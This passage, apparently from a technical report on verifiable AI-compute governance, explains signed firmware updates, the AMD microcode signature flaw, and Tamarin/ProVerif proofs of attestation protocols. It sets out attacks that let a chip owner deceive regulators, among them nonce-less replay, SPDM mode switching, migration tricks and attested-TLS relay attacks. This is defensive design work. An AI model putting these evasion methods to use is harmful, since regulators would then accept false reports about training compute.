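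A device that goes a long time without updates can also become unable to install new ones. In the protocol by Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, each update contains the key for checking the next one, so a device that has missed update 5 can't check update 6. A chip that has spent two years in a warehouse would have to install every change of signers in order. The treaty's administrators would need to keep all those updates available, and the device would have to accept each one in turn without letting the AI chip run until it reached the current version.

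Owners may also want assurance that future signers can't impose arbitrary rules. Dalrymple suggests updates that permanently narrow the range of possible policies. Aarne and Petrie discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, but this would prevent governments from responding to new evidence of danger. They also point out that a fair rule is hard to define precisely enough for a device to check. For example, a device could easily reject any policy that blocks runs below 10^23 FLOP, but not one that disadvantages a particular country.

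A more concrete protection is a permanent set of fallback rules. If the current rules expire without a replacement, the device switches to the fallback, which allows only small computations. No later update can remove it, so negotiations could fail without shutting down every chip. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that if someone finds a security flaw in the fallback, nobody can patch it without the owner's cooperation.

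The fallback is also an exception to rollback protection. If its version number is v₀, the second property becomes "v ≤ v′ or v′ = v₀". An owner who knows of a flaw in v₀ can get around the counter by withholding licences until the device switches to v₀. The first guarantee processors should probably omit the fallback and rely on lifetime extensions, which governments can stop signing if they discover a flaw. Aarne and Petrie also think a fallback would be too difficult to build into early versions.

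### A signature check built on the wrong function

All of this depends on the signature check, which can fail even when the code does exactly what its designers specified. AMD, for example, can issue signed patches for its processors' *microcode*, the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out programs. In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that the processors could accept patches that AMD had not signed. The flaw affects designs from Zen 1 to Zen 5, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026).

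AMD's check on microcode patches used short fingerprints of its public key and of the patch. Such fingerprints should come from a hash function, but AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that anyone who knows CMAC's key can find different inputs with the same output. Every processor must contain the key to check patches, and they all used the same one, so extracting it from one processor was enough to undermine the check on all the others.

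A proof that the code matched its specification would not have helped, because the specification itself required CMAC. A symbolic model would probably have missed the flaw too, because in such models two different inputs normally never give the same output, even when the attacker knows the key. A proof that reduces forgery to a hard problem could have exposed the flaw. To complete it, a cryptographer would have had to assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and would have seen that CMAC doesn't justify that assumption.

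AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a custom secure hash function. A separate security processor installs the new check before the main processor can load any patch. A complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer, and an operating system update is not enough. According to the official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56161* (2025), an attacker needs administrator access to the machine. The owner of a data centre already has this access. An owner who wanted to keep the flaw could decline the update or try to reinstall the old firmware, so the fix also depends on rollback protection.

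Designers of a guarantee processor should use a standard hash function that cryptographers have studied for years, rather than design their own. Petrie and Aarne's pseudocode uses SHA-256, and the Open Compute Project requires at least SHA-384.

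## How do Tamarin and ProVerif check an attestation protocol?

A device that runs the right firmware and policy still has to convince a distant verifier that it does. It does this through a protocol, and a protocol can fail even if every signature in it is sound. Tamarin and ProVerif, which researchers used on the update systems above, are two of the leading tools for finding such failures. A very small attestation protocol is enough to show how they work:

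1. The verifier sends device D a fresh random number n.
2. D returns its firmware measurement m (the hash that measured boot recorded) and a signature over n and m.

Real protocols add a great deal to this exchange, but the core is often the same. SPDM is an industry standard for communication between hardware components. *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, by Cremers, Dax and Naska, describes SPDM attestation as essentially a nonce and a reply that the device may sign.

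### Messages as terms

In the symbolic model, a message is not a string of bits but a *term*, an expression that records how someone built it. The term sign(x, k) is a signature on x under the private key k, pk(k) is the matching public key, and ⟨n, m⟩ is a pair. Equations determine what anyone can do with these terms:

verify(sign(x, k), x, pk(k)) = true

decrypt(encrypt(x, k), k) = x

Two terms are equal only if the equations make them equal. No equation recovers k from pk(k) or from sign(x, k), so an attacker can't recover k, even with unlimited time. A hash function normally has no equations, so nobody can invert it and two different inputs never collide. Dax (2025), in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification*, calls this the perfect cryptography assumption.

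The attacker controls the whole network, much as a data-centre owner controls every cable outside the secure enclosure. An attacker who holds n and m can build the pair ⟨n, m⟩, and one who also holds k can sign it. Without k, the attacker can get sign(⟨n, m⟩, k) only from someone who has already made it.

### The protocol as rules

Tamarin represents the system's state as a collection of facts. A rule removes some facts and adds others. In the notation below, adapted from Tamarin Prover's *Initial Example*, Fresh(x) supplies a new random value, In(x) is a message arriving from the attacker, and Out(x) is a message going to the attacker. A fact marked with an exclamation mark stays available after use. Rules can also record events, which don't affect the protocol but let the analyst state a goal.

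| Rule | Facts it needs | Event | Facts it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Fresh(sk) | – | !Key(D, sk), !Public(D, pk(sk)), Running(D, m₀), Out(pk(sk)) |
| Restart | Running(D, m), In(m′) | – | Running(D, m′) |
| Challenge | Fresh(n) | Sent(D, n) | Waiting(D, n), Out(n) |
| Report | !Key(D, sk), Running(D, m), In(n) | Reported(D, m, n) | Running(D, m), Out(⟨m, sign(⟨n, m⟩, sk)⟩) |
| Accept | Waiting(D, n), !Public(D, y), In(⟨m, s⟩) | Accepted(D, m, n) | – |

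Accept also requires verify(s, ⟨n, m⟩, y) = true. Tamarin enforces this by ignoring every run in which the check fails, as Tamarin Prover's *Property Specification* explains.

The Restart rule takes m′ from the attacker, so the owner can load any firmware, as measured boot also allows. The rule also removes the old Running fact, so a device runs only one firmware at a time.

The rules can fire in any order and any number of times, for any number of devices. A proof therefore covers arbitrarily many overlapping runs of the protocol, which no amount of testing could do. The goal is a statement about the order of events:

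Accepted(D, m, n) at t₃ ⇒ Sent(D, n) at some t₁ and Reported(D, m, n) at some t₂, with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

In words, if the verifier accepts m for n, then D produced that report after the verifier sent n.

### Searching for a counterexample

Tamarin tries to build a run that breaks the goal, and works backwards from the acceptance. For this protocol, the argument goes as follows:

1. Accept used up a Waiting(D, n) fact. Only Challenge produces one, so the verifier sent n earlier.
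2. Accept received a signature that passed the check. Only sign(⟨n, m⟩, sk) passes, where sk is a key that Setup created for D.
3. Perhaps the attacker built this signature. That would require sk, but no rule sends sk out and no equation extracts it, so this case is impossible.
4. The signature therefore came from Report, which recorded Reported(D, m, n) before the verifier accepted.
5. Report needed n as an input. Since n was a fresh value, the attacker could not have supplied it before the verifier sent it, so the report came after the challenge.

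Every case is either impossible or satisfies the goal. There is no counterexample, and the record of this search is the proof.

When the verifier accepts, the theorem guarantees only that D was running m at some moment after the challenge. D may already be running something else, because Restart can fire between Report and Accept.

A goal can also hold only because the model contains a mistake. If a typo in the Accept rule made every signature check fail, the verifier would never accept anything, so the goal would hold in every run. The Tamarin manual therefore recommends also checking that at least one run reaches the end of the protocol without any stolen keys.

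Tamarin sometimes doesn't finish, because no algorithm can decide every question of this kind, and even simple rules can make its search loop. To find out where a Running fact came from, Tamarin may try Restart, which needs an earlier Running fact, which may have come from another Restart, and so on. The proof above doesn't need to trace a Running fact, but larger proofs do. Analysts then prove intermediate results by induction on the length of the run, or write scripts that choose which question Tamarin works on next. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) relies heavily on both methods to analyse AMD's system for protecting virtual machines from the operator of the computer.

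### Removing the nonce

Suppose the device signs only m. The verifier still sends n to start the exchange, but the reply no longer depends on it, so step 5 of the proof fails. An owner can then do the following:

1. Setup gives D its key. D runs firmware with measurement g, which counts training operations correctly.
2. Report fires. D signs g, and the owner keeps a copy of the reply.
3. Restart fires. The owner loads firmware with measurement b, which undercounts.
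4. Challenge fires. The verifier sends n, and the owner blocks it.
5. The owner sends the old reply. Its signature is valid, so Accept fires and the verifier believes that D is running g.

The goal fails because the report came before the challenge. Tamarin's own counterexample would probably leave out step 3, because replaying an old report breaks the goal whether or not the firmware has changed.

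Without the nonce, the protocol would still satisfy a weaker goal, that D reported m at some time before the acceptance. Tamarin would mark that goal as verified, and a reader who didn't check what the goal was might conclude that the protocol was secure.

The original goal allows the verifier to accept the same report twice. The rules above happen to prevent this, because Accept uses up the Waiting fact. But if a verifier kept n on file, the owner could submit the same report again without breaking the goal. That would matter if each accepted report earned the owner a new licence. A stronger goal, called *injective*, requires a separate report for each acceptance. *ProVerif 2.05* (Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with payments, where a server should complete one transaction for each one that the client starts.

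### Revealing the key

So far, the attacker has had no way to get sk. A key-reveal rule provides one:

| Rule | Facts it needs | Event | Facts it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | !Key(D, sk) | Revealed(D) | Out(sk) |

With the nonce back in place, Tamarin now finds a forgery:

1. Setup gives D its key.
2. Reveal fires, and the attacker learns sk.
3. Challenge fires, and the attacker receives n.
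4. The attacker computes sign(⟨n, g⟩, sk) and sends it with g.
5. Accept fires.

D never made a report, and may be running other firmware or be switched off. The nonce doesn't help, because the attacker signs after seeing it. The verifier can't detect the forgery either, since the forged signature and a genuine one are the same term.

The original goal is now false, so the analyst adds an exception:

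Accepted(D, m, n) at t₃ ⇒ (Sent(D, n) at t₁ and Reported(D, m, n) at t₂, with t₁ < t₂ < t₃) or Revealed(D) at some t₀ < t₃

Tamarin can prove this version. In step 3 of the proof, the attacker can now build the signature, but only after Reveal has fired for D, and the exception covers that case.

Because the exception names D, a key stolen from one device leaves the guarantee intact for every other device. Tamarin would also prove the lemma if the exception read "or someone has revealed some device's key", but the guarantee would then no longer hold for any device in the fleet once an adversary had extracted the key from a single chip. The exception in the manual's example of a signed message is broader than it needs to be, since it covers a leak of either party's key although only the sender signs anything.

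The condition t₀ < t₃ means a later leak does not invalidate an earlier acceptance. But someone who first sees the report after the leak can't rely on it, because the attacker could have forged it.

Both versions of the theorem assume that nobody extracts the key from the chip, so neither proves that the key is secret. The assumption is implicit in the model without the Reveal rule, and adding the rule makes it an explicit condition. Tamarin can prove that the attacker learns sk only if Reveal fires, which means the protocol's own messages never leak the key. Whether someone can extract the key from the chip depends on the hardware, which this proof doesn't cover.

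### ProVerif's clauses

ProVerif starts from a description that looks more like a program, and translates it into *Horn clauses*, which are statements of the form "if A and B, then C". *The Security Protocol Verifier ProVerif and its Horn Clause Resolution Algorithm* (2022) gives an overview. Writing attacker(x) for "the attacker can obtain x", the important clauses for this protocol are roughly:

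(1) attacker(x) and attacker(k) ⇒ attacker(sign(x, k))

(2) attacker(n) and attacker(m) and Reported(D, m, n) ⇒ attacker(sign(⟨n, m⟩, sk))

(3) attacker(sign(⟨n, m⟩, sk)) ⇒ Accepted(D, m, n)

Clause 1 says that anyone with a key can sign. Clause 2 is the device and clause 3 is the verifier. ProVerif combines clauses whenever the conclusion of one matches a condition of another. Putting clause 2 into clause 3 gives

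attacker(n) and attacker(m) and Reported(D, m, n) ⇒ Accepted(D, m, n)

Combining clause 1 with clause 3 gives a route to acceptance without a report, but that route requires attacker(sk), which no clause provides. Every usable route to Accepted therefore has Reported as a condition, which proves that D made the report. ProVerif can prove the order of events similarly, by making Sent(D, n) a condition for the attacker to learn n. A key-reveal rule becomes the clause Revealed(D) ⇒ attacker(sk), which makes the route without a report usable and leads to the same exception as before.

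A clause never runs out, however often ProVerif uses it. This helps ProVerif to cover an unlimited number of sessions automatically, a strength that Blanchet (2016), in *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif*, emphasises. But it can also produce attacks that don't exist. Suppose a device lets its owner choose between policies P and Q once, burns a fuse, and signs the choice. The owner can get sign(P, sk) or sign(Q, sk), but never both. The clauses are

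attacker(P) ⇒ attacker(sign(P, sk))

attacker(Q) ⇒ attacker(sign(Q, sk))

Nothing here records that the fuse has burnt, so ProVerif derives that the owner can get both signatures. In Tamarin, the choice would use up a fact such as Unburnt(D), so the owner could not choose again.

To guard against this, ProVerif tries to turn any attack it derives from the clauses into an actual run of the protocol. Here that attempt would fail, and ProVerif would report that it can neither prove nor refute the goal.

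| | Tamarin | ProVerif |
|---|---|---|
| The goal holds in the model | "verified", with a proof | "true" |
| An attack exists in the model | A run that breaks the goal | "false", with a run that breaks the goal |
| No answer | Keeps searching, or runs out of memory | "cannot be proved", or keeps searching |

The clauses allow everything a real attacker could do and sometimes more, so "true" is a reliable answer about the model. "False" is also reliable, because ProVerif gives it only after finding a run in which the attack succeeds. A person has to examine the derivation only when the answer is "cannot be proved".

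In an example from the ProVerif manual by Blanchet and colleagues, a server signs a new session key together with its own public key, and encrypts the result for whichever client asked. ProVerif found a real attack on this protocol. An attacker can request a key, decrypt the reply, and encrypt the signed part again for a different client, which then encrypts a secret with a key the attacker knows and sends it. The attack works because the signature, though genuine, does not cover the client's identity.

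ProVerif has trouble with counters and other stored values that change over time, for the same reason it has trouble with the fuse. Paradžik and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for choosing Tamarin. Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues still managed to use ProVerif to prove that a firmware version never decreases.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats the measurement m as a name and does not connect it with what the firmware does. Paradžik and colleagues knew of no protocol tool that could treat a program both as data to measure and as behaviour to run, so they represented each program's measurement by a constant and wrote the program's behaviour separately as a fixed set of rules. A proof about the protocol therefore does not establish that approved firmware counts training operations correctly.

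The Report rule also always uses the true measurement, and real protocols tend to make the same assumption. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 protocols for checking many devices at once. According to the review, designers assume that the attestation code in a device's trusted part gives correct results unless the attacker has physical access, which the owner of a guarantee processor does have.

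The rules also don't include the location of any device. An owner could receive a challenge meant for a machine in one building and forward it to D in another. D would answer, the signature check would pass, and the goal would hold, because D did make the report. A regulator who wants to know about a particular rack needs separate evidence of which device is in it, for example from an inspection.

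Terms have no timing or power consumption, so the tools can't discover a side channel. An analyst who already suspects one can represent its effect with a key-reveal rule.

Tamarin and ProVerif also don't detect errors in the code. In the model, the pair ⟨n, m⟩ can be read in only one way, but a program has to turn it into bytes. If the program simply joins the two parts, nonce 12 with measurement 3 produces the same bytes as nonce 1 with measurement 23. Fixing the length of each part prevents this, but somebody has to check that the code enforces those lengths.

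Analysts can model some real weaknesses by adding equations or attacker abilities. Many common hash functions, including SHA-256, allow *length extension*, which means that someone who knows H(x) but not x can compute the hash of x followed by certain further data. Dax and co-authors gave Tamarin's attacker this ability, along with several kinds of collision, and Tamarin found known and new attacks on protocols. An analyst could have modelled the collisions in AMD's microcode check in a similar way, but would first have had to suspect that AMD's function was weak.

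### Probabilities and running code

A *computational* proof makes weaker assumptions about the cryptography. Messages are strings of bits, the attacker is any algorithm that runs in a feasible time, and the result is a limit on the probability of an attack. Suppose n has 256 bits, the device has signed reports for q different nonces, and the verifier sends v challenges. The attacker can succeed without the key in two ways. A challenge may happen to repeat a nonce that the device signed earlier, which has a probability of at most qv/2^256. Otherwise the attacker has to forge a signature on a new message. If ε is the probability of doing that with the available computing power, then

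Pr[attack] ≤ qv/2^256 + ε

Even if q and v are both 2^40 (about a trillion), the first part is only 2^−176. The symbolic model treats both parts as zero, which is harmless here.

In Tamarin's symbolic model, nobody can guess a fresh value, whatever its length, so the proof would be the same if the protocol used a 32-bit nonce. But with a nonce that short, an owner whose device signs 1,000 reports a second could run approved firmware for about 50 days, collect a report for every possible nonce, and then load different firmware. The owner could then answer every later challenge with a report from the collection.

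CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt help people write and check computational proofs. Such a proof usually transforms the real protocol into an obviously secure one in small steps, and bounds how much each step can change the attacker's chance of success. Dax wrote in 2025 that these tools did not yet scale to the complexity of real communication protocols. AI may have eased this limit since then, as it has for proofs about cryptographic code. Either way, the two-message exchange above is simple enough for a computational proof, and a guarantee processor's designers could reasonably ask for one alongside a symbolic analysis of the full protocol.

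Neither kind of proof applies to the firmware unless someone connects the model to the code, for example by deriving the model from the program. Blanchet and colleagues cite work by Bhargavan and others that used ProVerif to analyse protocol implementations written in F#, including one of TLS, which secures web connections. *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* (2020) extracts a model from code in C, the usual language for firmware, and checks it with ProVerif. It then applies a theorem by which a symbolic proof also gives a computational one for certain sets of cryptographic operations.

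This would be worth doing for a guarantee processor, where the code could be quite short. It has to read n, fetch m from the protected register and sign the two together. An auditor would want a proof that the code signs exactly that pair, in an unambiguous encoding, and that no other code on the device can use the same key to sign something that looks like a report.

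## What have formal analyses of real attestation protocols found?

The attestation protocols in commercial hardware involve far more than a challenge and a reply. They let devices choose between several kinds of key, track programs that move between machines, and carry reports over encrypted connections. Researchers have analysed several of these protocols with Tamarin and ProVerif, and most of the flaws they found were where two parts of a system meet.

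### SPDM and its three modes

SPDM (the Security Protocol and Data Model) lets one hardware component check the identity and firmware of another. DMTF, a group whose members include Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google, publishes the standard. *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2024) describes SPDM as a foundation for confidential computing on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100. Confidential computing protects data while a processor is using it. A guarantee processor could also use SPDM to check the AI chip beside it.

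In SPDM, a Requester asks questions and a Responder answers them. The two first agree on a version of the protocol and a set of algorithms. The Requester can then ask for measurements, such as firmware hashes. The devices can also open an encrypted session, in one of three modes:

- **Certificates.** The Requester picks a secret number a and sends g^a, and the Responder picks b and sends g^b. Both can then compute g^(ab), which an eavesdropper cannot. (This is called a Diffie–Hellman exchange.) The Responder signs the messages so far with the key in its certificate. The Requester signs only if the Responder demands it.
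- **Pre-shared public keys.** The exchange is the same, but the factory has already given each device its partner's public key, so neither needs a certificate.
- **Pre-shared symmetric key (PSK).** The factory has given both devices the same secret key. Neither signs anything, and each proves its identity by computing a message authentication code that requires the key.

Cremers and colleagues published the first formal analysis of SPDM in 2023. The protocol was too complex to model all at once, so they built four Tamarin models, one for attestation outside a session and one for each of the three modes. Tamarin proved that the session keys stay secret and that the devices correctly authenticate each other in each mode. But a real device may support all three modes, and none of the models represented such a device.

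### Switching modes halfway

The same researchers later combined their earlier models into one, which took three to four months. The combined model has 71 rules, compared with 41 in the largest earlier model. They expected the combination to be secure but hard to prove secure, but Tamarin found an attack on the PSK mode.

The attack depends on how the devices derive the temporary key K that protects the rest of the handshake:

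K = KDF(g^(ab)) in certificate mode

K = KDF(PSK) in PSK mode

KDF is a key derivation function, which turns one secret into others. Suppose an attacker knows neither the pre-shared key nor any device's private key:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode and sends g^a. The Responder answers with g^b and stores K = KDF(g^(ab)). The attacker chose a, so it can compute K too.
2. To prove its identity in this mode, the attacker would have to sign the exchange, which it can't do. It instead sends the closing message of the PSK mode, which contains no signature, only a message authentication code made with a key derived from K.
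3. The Responder checks the code with the K it has stored, and the code is correct.
4. In PSK mode, a correct code is supposed to show that the sender knows the pre-shared key. The Responder therefore treats the attacker as the partner it was paired with at the factory.

Suppose an AI chip obeys only the guarantee processor with which it shares a factory key. An attacker with access to the link between them could use this flaw to impersonate the guarantee processor and tell the chip that an expired licence was still valid, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography.

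Both the standard and the software allowed this sequence of messages. Cremers and colleagues carried out the attack on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation, and confirmed the flaw in versions 1.0.0 to 2.3.1. A Rust implementation, the only other one they could examine that supported the PSK mode, had the same flaw. DMTF rated its severity 9.0 out of 10 and released a patch about two months after the report.

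The fix is a single check. The Responder records whether a session began in PSK mode and rejects a closing message that doesn't match that mode. libspdm already had a variable for this but used it mainly in the Requester. With the check added, Tamarin proved four properties of the full model: the Responder's identity is authentic, measurements arrive unaltered, the devices authenticate each other correctly in every mode, and the handshake keys stay secret. The attacker in this model controls the network and can obtain a false certificate in an honest device's name, but does not get the honest devices' own keys.

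The 2023 proofs were correct for a device with only one mode. A guarantee processor's designers could therefore avoid this kind of problem by leaving out the modes they don't need. If they need more than one mode, they should analyse those modes together.

The way analysts describe a protocol also affects what they can find. In the full model, each step is a separate rule that can apply whenever its conditions hold. If the researchers had instead written the PSK mode as a short program that receives an opening message and then a closing message, they would have missed the attack, because the closing message could never have followed the opening of another mode. ProVerif's program-like input makes this style natural. For this reason, Cremers and colleagues suggest re-examining earlier models of other large protocols, including Bluetooth and card payments.

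SPDM still lets manufacturers define their own messages, and a badly designed one could undo most of the guarantees. It has no standard message for reporting training operations, so a guarantee processor designer who added one would have to extend the formal model and prove the properties again. Version 1.3 of the standard also added more ways to install keys while the protocol is running, which Cremers and colleagues think should happen only under well-defined procedures.

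### A true report about the wrong machine

AMD's SEV-SNP protects virtual machines, which AMD calls guests. A security processor inside the chip signs reports that identify the chip, its firmware version and the software the guest started with. The cloud company operating the computer can also move a running guest to another computer without interrupting it, which is called live migration.

Paradžik and colleagues tested 42 security properties of this system. Tamarin proved 37 of them, including all those about the secrecy of keys and the freshness of reports. The other five fail only for guests that allow migration. In one of the attacks, the cloud company does the following:

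1. The guest, running on machine A, asks the firmware for a report. It encrypts the request with a key that it shares with the firmware.
2. The company holds the request back and moves the guest to machine B. The shared key moves with it.
3. The company delivers the request to B's firmware, which can decrypt it. The firmware signs a report that names B.
4. The customer concludes that the guest was running on B when it asked for the report.

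If A has old firmware with a known security hole and B is up to date, the customer wrongly believes that the guest was safe. The company could mislead the customer in much the same way without delaying any messages. It could run the guest on A and move it briefly to B whenever a report was due, so that every report was accurate when B signed it.

AMD's specification leaves enforcement of migration rules to a program called the migration agent, but doesn't say what the rules are. Paradžik and colleagues propose that AMD specify them and warn customers that the chip identity and firmware version in a report may not describe the machine where the guest usually runs. In the model, moving guests only between machines with the same firmware version stopped the back-and-forth attack. Replacing the shared key after each move would also stop the delayed request, but the researchers hesitate to recommend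 this because they don't see how to do it without restarting the guest.

The researchers reported the findings to AMD but did not try the attacks on real hardware, because open-source software could not yet migrate SEV-SNP guests. They made no claim about the effect on deployed systems. A customer can avoid the problem by forbidding migration when the guest starts.

Developers regularly save a training run's progress and may resume it on other chips, so a report about the firmware on the current chips does not show which firmware counted earlier operations. The receipts in the flexHEG design should therefore record the firmware version for every stretch of work.

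The analysis also shows how many secrets a commercial system can depend on. The guarantee for the small protocol in the previous section had an exception for one key. Paradžik and colleagues' strongest goal for report integrity has exceptions for seven secrets, including two of AMD's signing keys, the secret inside the chip, and the keys of the migration agents on both machines.

### Starting the model earlier

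Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA protect virtual machines in a similar way. A 2021 ProVerif analysis, *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification*, covered how TDX produces and checks an attestation report. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues added the two earlier phases in *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*. The manufacturer sets up the long-term keys during provisioning, and the machine prepares its attestation keys during initialisation. Several properties no longer held when the model included initialisation.

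In TDX, one program creates the attestation key, and a second program signs a certificate for it with a key that Intel has certified. A model that begins with attestation assumes the attestation key is already certified, so it can't show whether anyone else could get such a certificate. For example, an attacker who controlled the second program could have it certify the attacker's own key, then use that key to sign any report.

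The result therefore depends on which components the analyst trusts. Together, these make up the *trusted computing base*, and Intel had published its own account of what it contained. Sardar (2024), in a talk with the same title as the paper, compares Intel's version with one that the researchers propose:

| | Intel's trusted base | Researchers' trusted base |
|---|---|---|
| Reports arrive unaltered | Fails | Holds |
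| Reports are fresh | Fails | Holds |
| Attestation keys stay secret | Fails | Holds |
| The verifier knows which machine is answering | Fails | Fails |

Intel corrected its white paper after Sardar reported the problem. No code had to change, but customers had been relying on a component that they didn't know they had to trust. Auditors of a guarantee processor should have a complete list of the components that must be trusted, and a formal model that starts in the factory would help them check it.

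The work also included the first formal analysis of attestation in Arm's CCA. According to *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*, the ProVerif analysis of CCA assumes that the verifier has the correct public key for the platform. Under a treaty, someone would have to compile a list of these keys for all guarantee processors. A government that secretly added a false key to the list could sign reports for a nonexistent device without invalidating the proof.

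*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) points out that these models cover attestation but not the protection of a virtual machine's memory. A virtual machine could therefore have a sound attestation report and still leak its data.

### Binding a report to a connection

Even with the researchers' trusted base, a TDX verifier can receive a genuine, fresh report without knowing which machine is answering. This becomes a practical problem when the verifier then uses the connection for something else.

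*Attested TLS* adds a report to TLS, the protocol for secure web connections, so a client can check the software at the other end before relying on it. Suppose a regulator uses attested TLS to receive hourly totals from a guarantee processor during a long training run. The regulator checks a report once, then accepts whatever arrives over the connection.

The owner could mount a relay attack by putting another computer between the regulator and a genuine guarantee processor. This computer opens a separate connection to each, passes the regulator's challenge to the processor, and returns the processor's report. The report is valid, so the regulator accepts it, and the computer in the middle then sends the regulator false totals.

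To prevent it, the device has to *bind* the report to the connection, which means including a value in the signed report that fits only that connection. The regulator compares this value with its own end. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, states the goal roughly as follows:

Client(e, k₁) and Device(e, k₂) ⇒ k₁ = k₂

The goal is that if the client accepts report e on a connection with key k₁, and the device made e on a connection with key k₂, then the two keys are the same. A relay attack uses two connections with different keys, so the goal fails.

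Whether the binding works depends on the value in the report:

| Value in the report | What happens in a relay attack |
|---|---|
| The client's nonce | The computer in the middle forwards the nonce, and the client notices nothing |
| The device's public key for TLS | The client notices, unless the attacker also has the matching private key |
| A value derived from the connection's shared secret | The value does not match, and the client rejects the report |

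The third option works because of the Diffie–Hellman exchange. If the regulator's secret number is x, the device's is y, and an attacker in the middle uses a with the regulator and b with the device, then the regulator's connection has the shared secret g^(xa) and the device's has g^(by). The attacker has no feasible way to make these equal.

### Relay attacks on deployed systems

Several companies put the report inside the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes a ProVerif analysis of seven ways to bind such a report. The analysis found all seven insecure. They use nonces, the device's public key, a value computed from the client's first message, or some combination of these, but none includes a secret that the two sides share.

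The affected products include Cocos AI, a platform for processing confidential data with AI, and Contrast, from the company Edgeless Systems. Sardar also lists Meta's AI system. The researchers first informed a vendor in October 2025, and the vendor disclosed the flaw publicly in February 2026. A month later, the flaw in Cocos AI was assigned the identifier CVE-2026-33697 and a severity of 7.5 out of 10. It affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*. OpenCVE's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* (2026) says that there is no complete workaround, although up-to-date firmware and stricter checks reduce the risk.

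The severity is open to dispute because the attack on Cocos AI requires the temporary private key that the device uses for TLS. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a different defence, treats binding to the server's certificate as robust and binding to a nonce alone as weak. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in the binding and leaves the hardware's root of trust intact. (Van Lare works for Anjuna, a company that sells an alternative.)

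Sardar and colleagues reply that a valid report doesn't show that the TLS key is safe. Ordinary software in the virtual machine usually generates this key, and the hardware signs the public half without checking how the software generated the key. They cite a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a key made from such numbers. The owner of a guarantee processor can attack it physically for years, so its designers should choose a binding that holds even if the TLS key leaks.

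Earlier checks had missed the flaw. Sardar says the security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system extensively, but without formal methods. An earlier ProVerif analysis by some of the same researchers, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), also missed it. The paper examines two designs in which the attestation report replaces the usual TLS certificate, and describes a different problem, the *diversion attack*, in which an attacker redirects the client to another machine. The client can tell that the machine is of the right kind, but not that it is the intended one. The researchers fixed this in their model and then stated a new goal about connection keys, which exposed the relay attack.

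*TEE Anchor* considers diversion dangerous only if it leads to a machine that the attacker can physically attack. The owner of thousands of guarantee processors needs to break into only one, and can then divert every regulator's connection to it. The regulator should therefore use a list of the devices in each data centre to check that each report comes from the device it meant to contact.

### Attestation after the handshake

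Sardar and colleagues recommend finishing the TLS handshake before attestation. The device then signs a report containing a value derived from the completed connection's keys, and the client does not rely on anything from the device until it has checked the report. This approach does not require changes to the TLS protocol.

One reason to send the report after the handshake is that a report sent during it can't contain a value derived from the key that encrypts the data. In TLS, that key depends on the shared secret and the preceding handshake messages, including the one that carries the report. The report could instead contain a value derived from an earlier handshake key, which would be much better than a nonce, but that earlier key isn't the one that protects the data.

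The other reason is that long connections need repeated attestation anyway. A guarantee processor might restart or install new firmware during a months-long training run. If the device can produce reports after the handshake, a separate method for the first report adds only complexity.

Sardar (2026) knows of no attacks on attestation after the handshake. This is weaker evidence than a proof, and the exact design used in a guarantee processor would need its own analysis. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) instead proposes that the device attest to its own part of the Diffie–Hellman exchange, g^y, during the handshake. The client sends its data only after verifying the attestation report. This approach saves time and needs no change to the TLS messages.

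The industry has begun to respond. One vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn in July 2026, and the company Privasys switched two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. Meta had updated its specification to include the server's public key, but this is one of the seven methods that failed in ProVerif.

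### The analyses side by side

None of these analyses covers Nvidia's GPU attestation as a whole. The SPDM proofs are relevant, but SPDM leaves the content of the measurements to each manufacturer, so the proofs don't show that an Nvidia chip measures the right firmware or that the verifier interprets the measurements correctly.

| Protocol | Tool | Properties proved | Flaw found | Assumptions about keys |
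|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDM 1.2, each mode alone | Tamarin | Secrecy of session keys; authentication | None that breaks these properties | Honest devices' keys stay secret |
| SPDM 1.2, all modes together | Tamarin | After the fix: authentication, intact measurements, secret handshake keys | An attacker could switch modes and pose as a trusted partner | Honest devices' keys stay secret; false certificates are possible |
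| AMD SEV-SNP | Tamarin | 37 of 42 security properties | With migration, a report can describe a machine other than the one the guest was using | Explicit exceptions for leaked keys, including the chip's secret and AMD's signing keys |
| Intel TDX | ProVerif | With the researchers' trusted base: intact and fresh reports, secret attestation keys | Intel's trusted base was insufficient; the verifier can't tell which machine is answering | The components in the trusted base protect their keys |
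| Attested TLS, report during the handshake | ProVerif | None of the seven bindings was secure | Relay attacks | The attacker doesn't need the attestation key; some bindings fail only if the TLS key leaks |

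## Which keys must stay secret, and what fails if one leaks?

The proofs about attestation assume that each device keeps a private key secret from its owner, who has the device and can try to read out whatever it contains. Secure boot, updates and rollback protection don't need this assumption.

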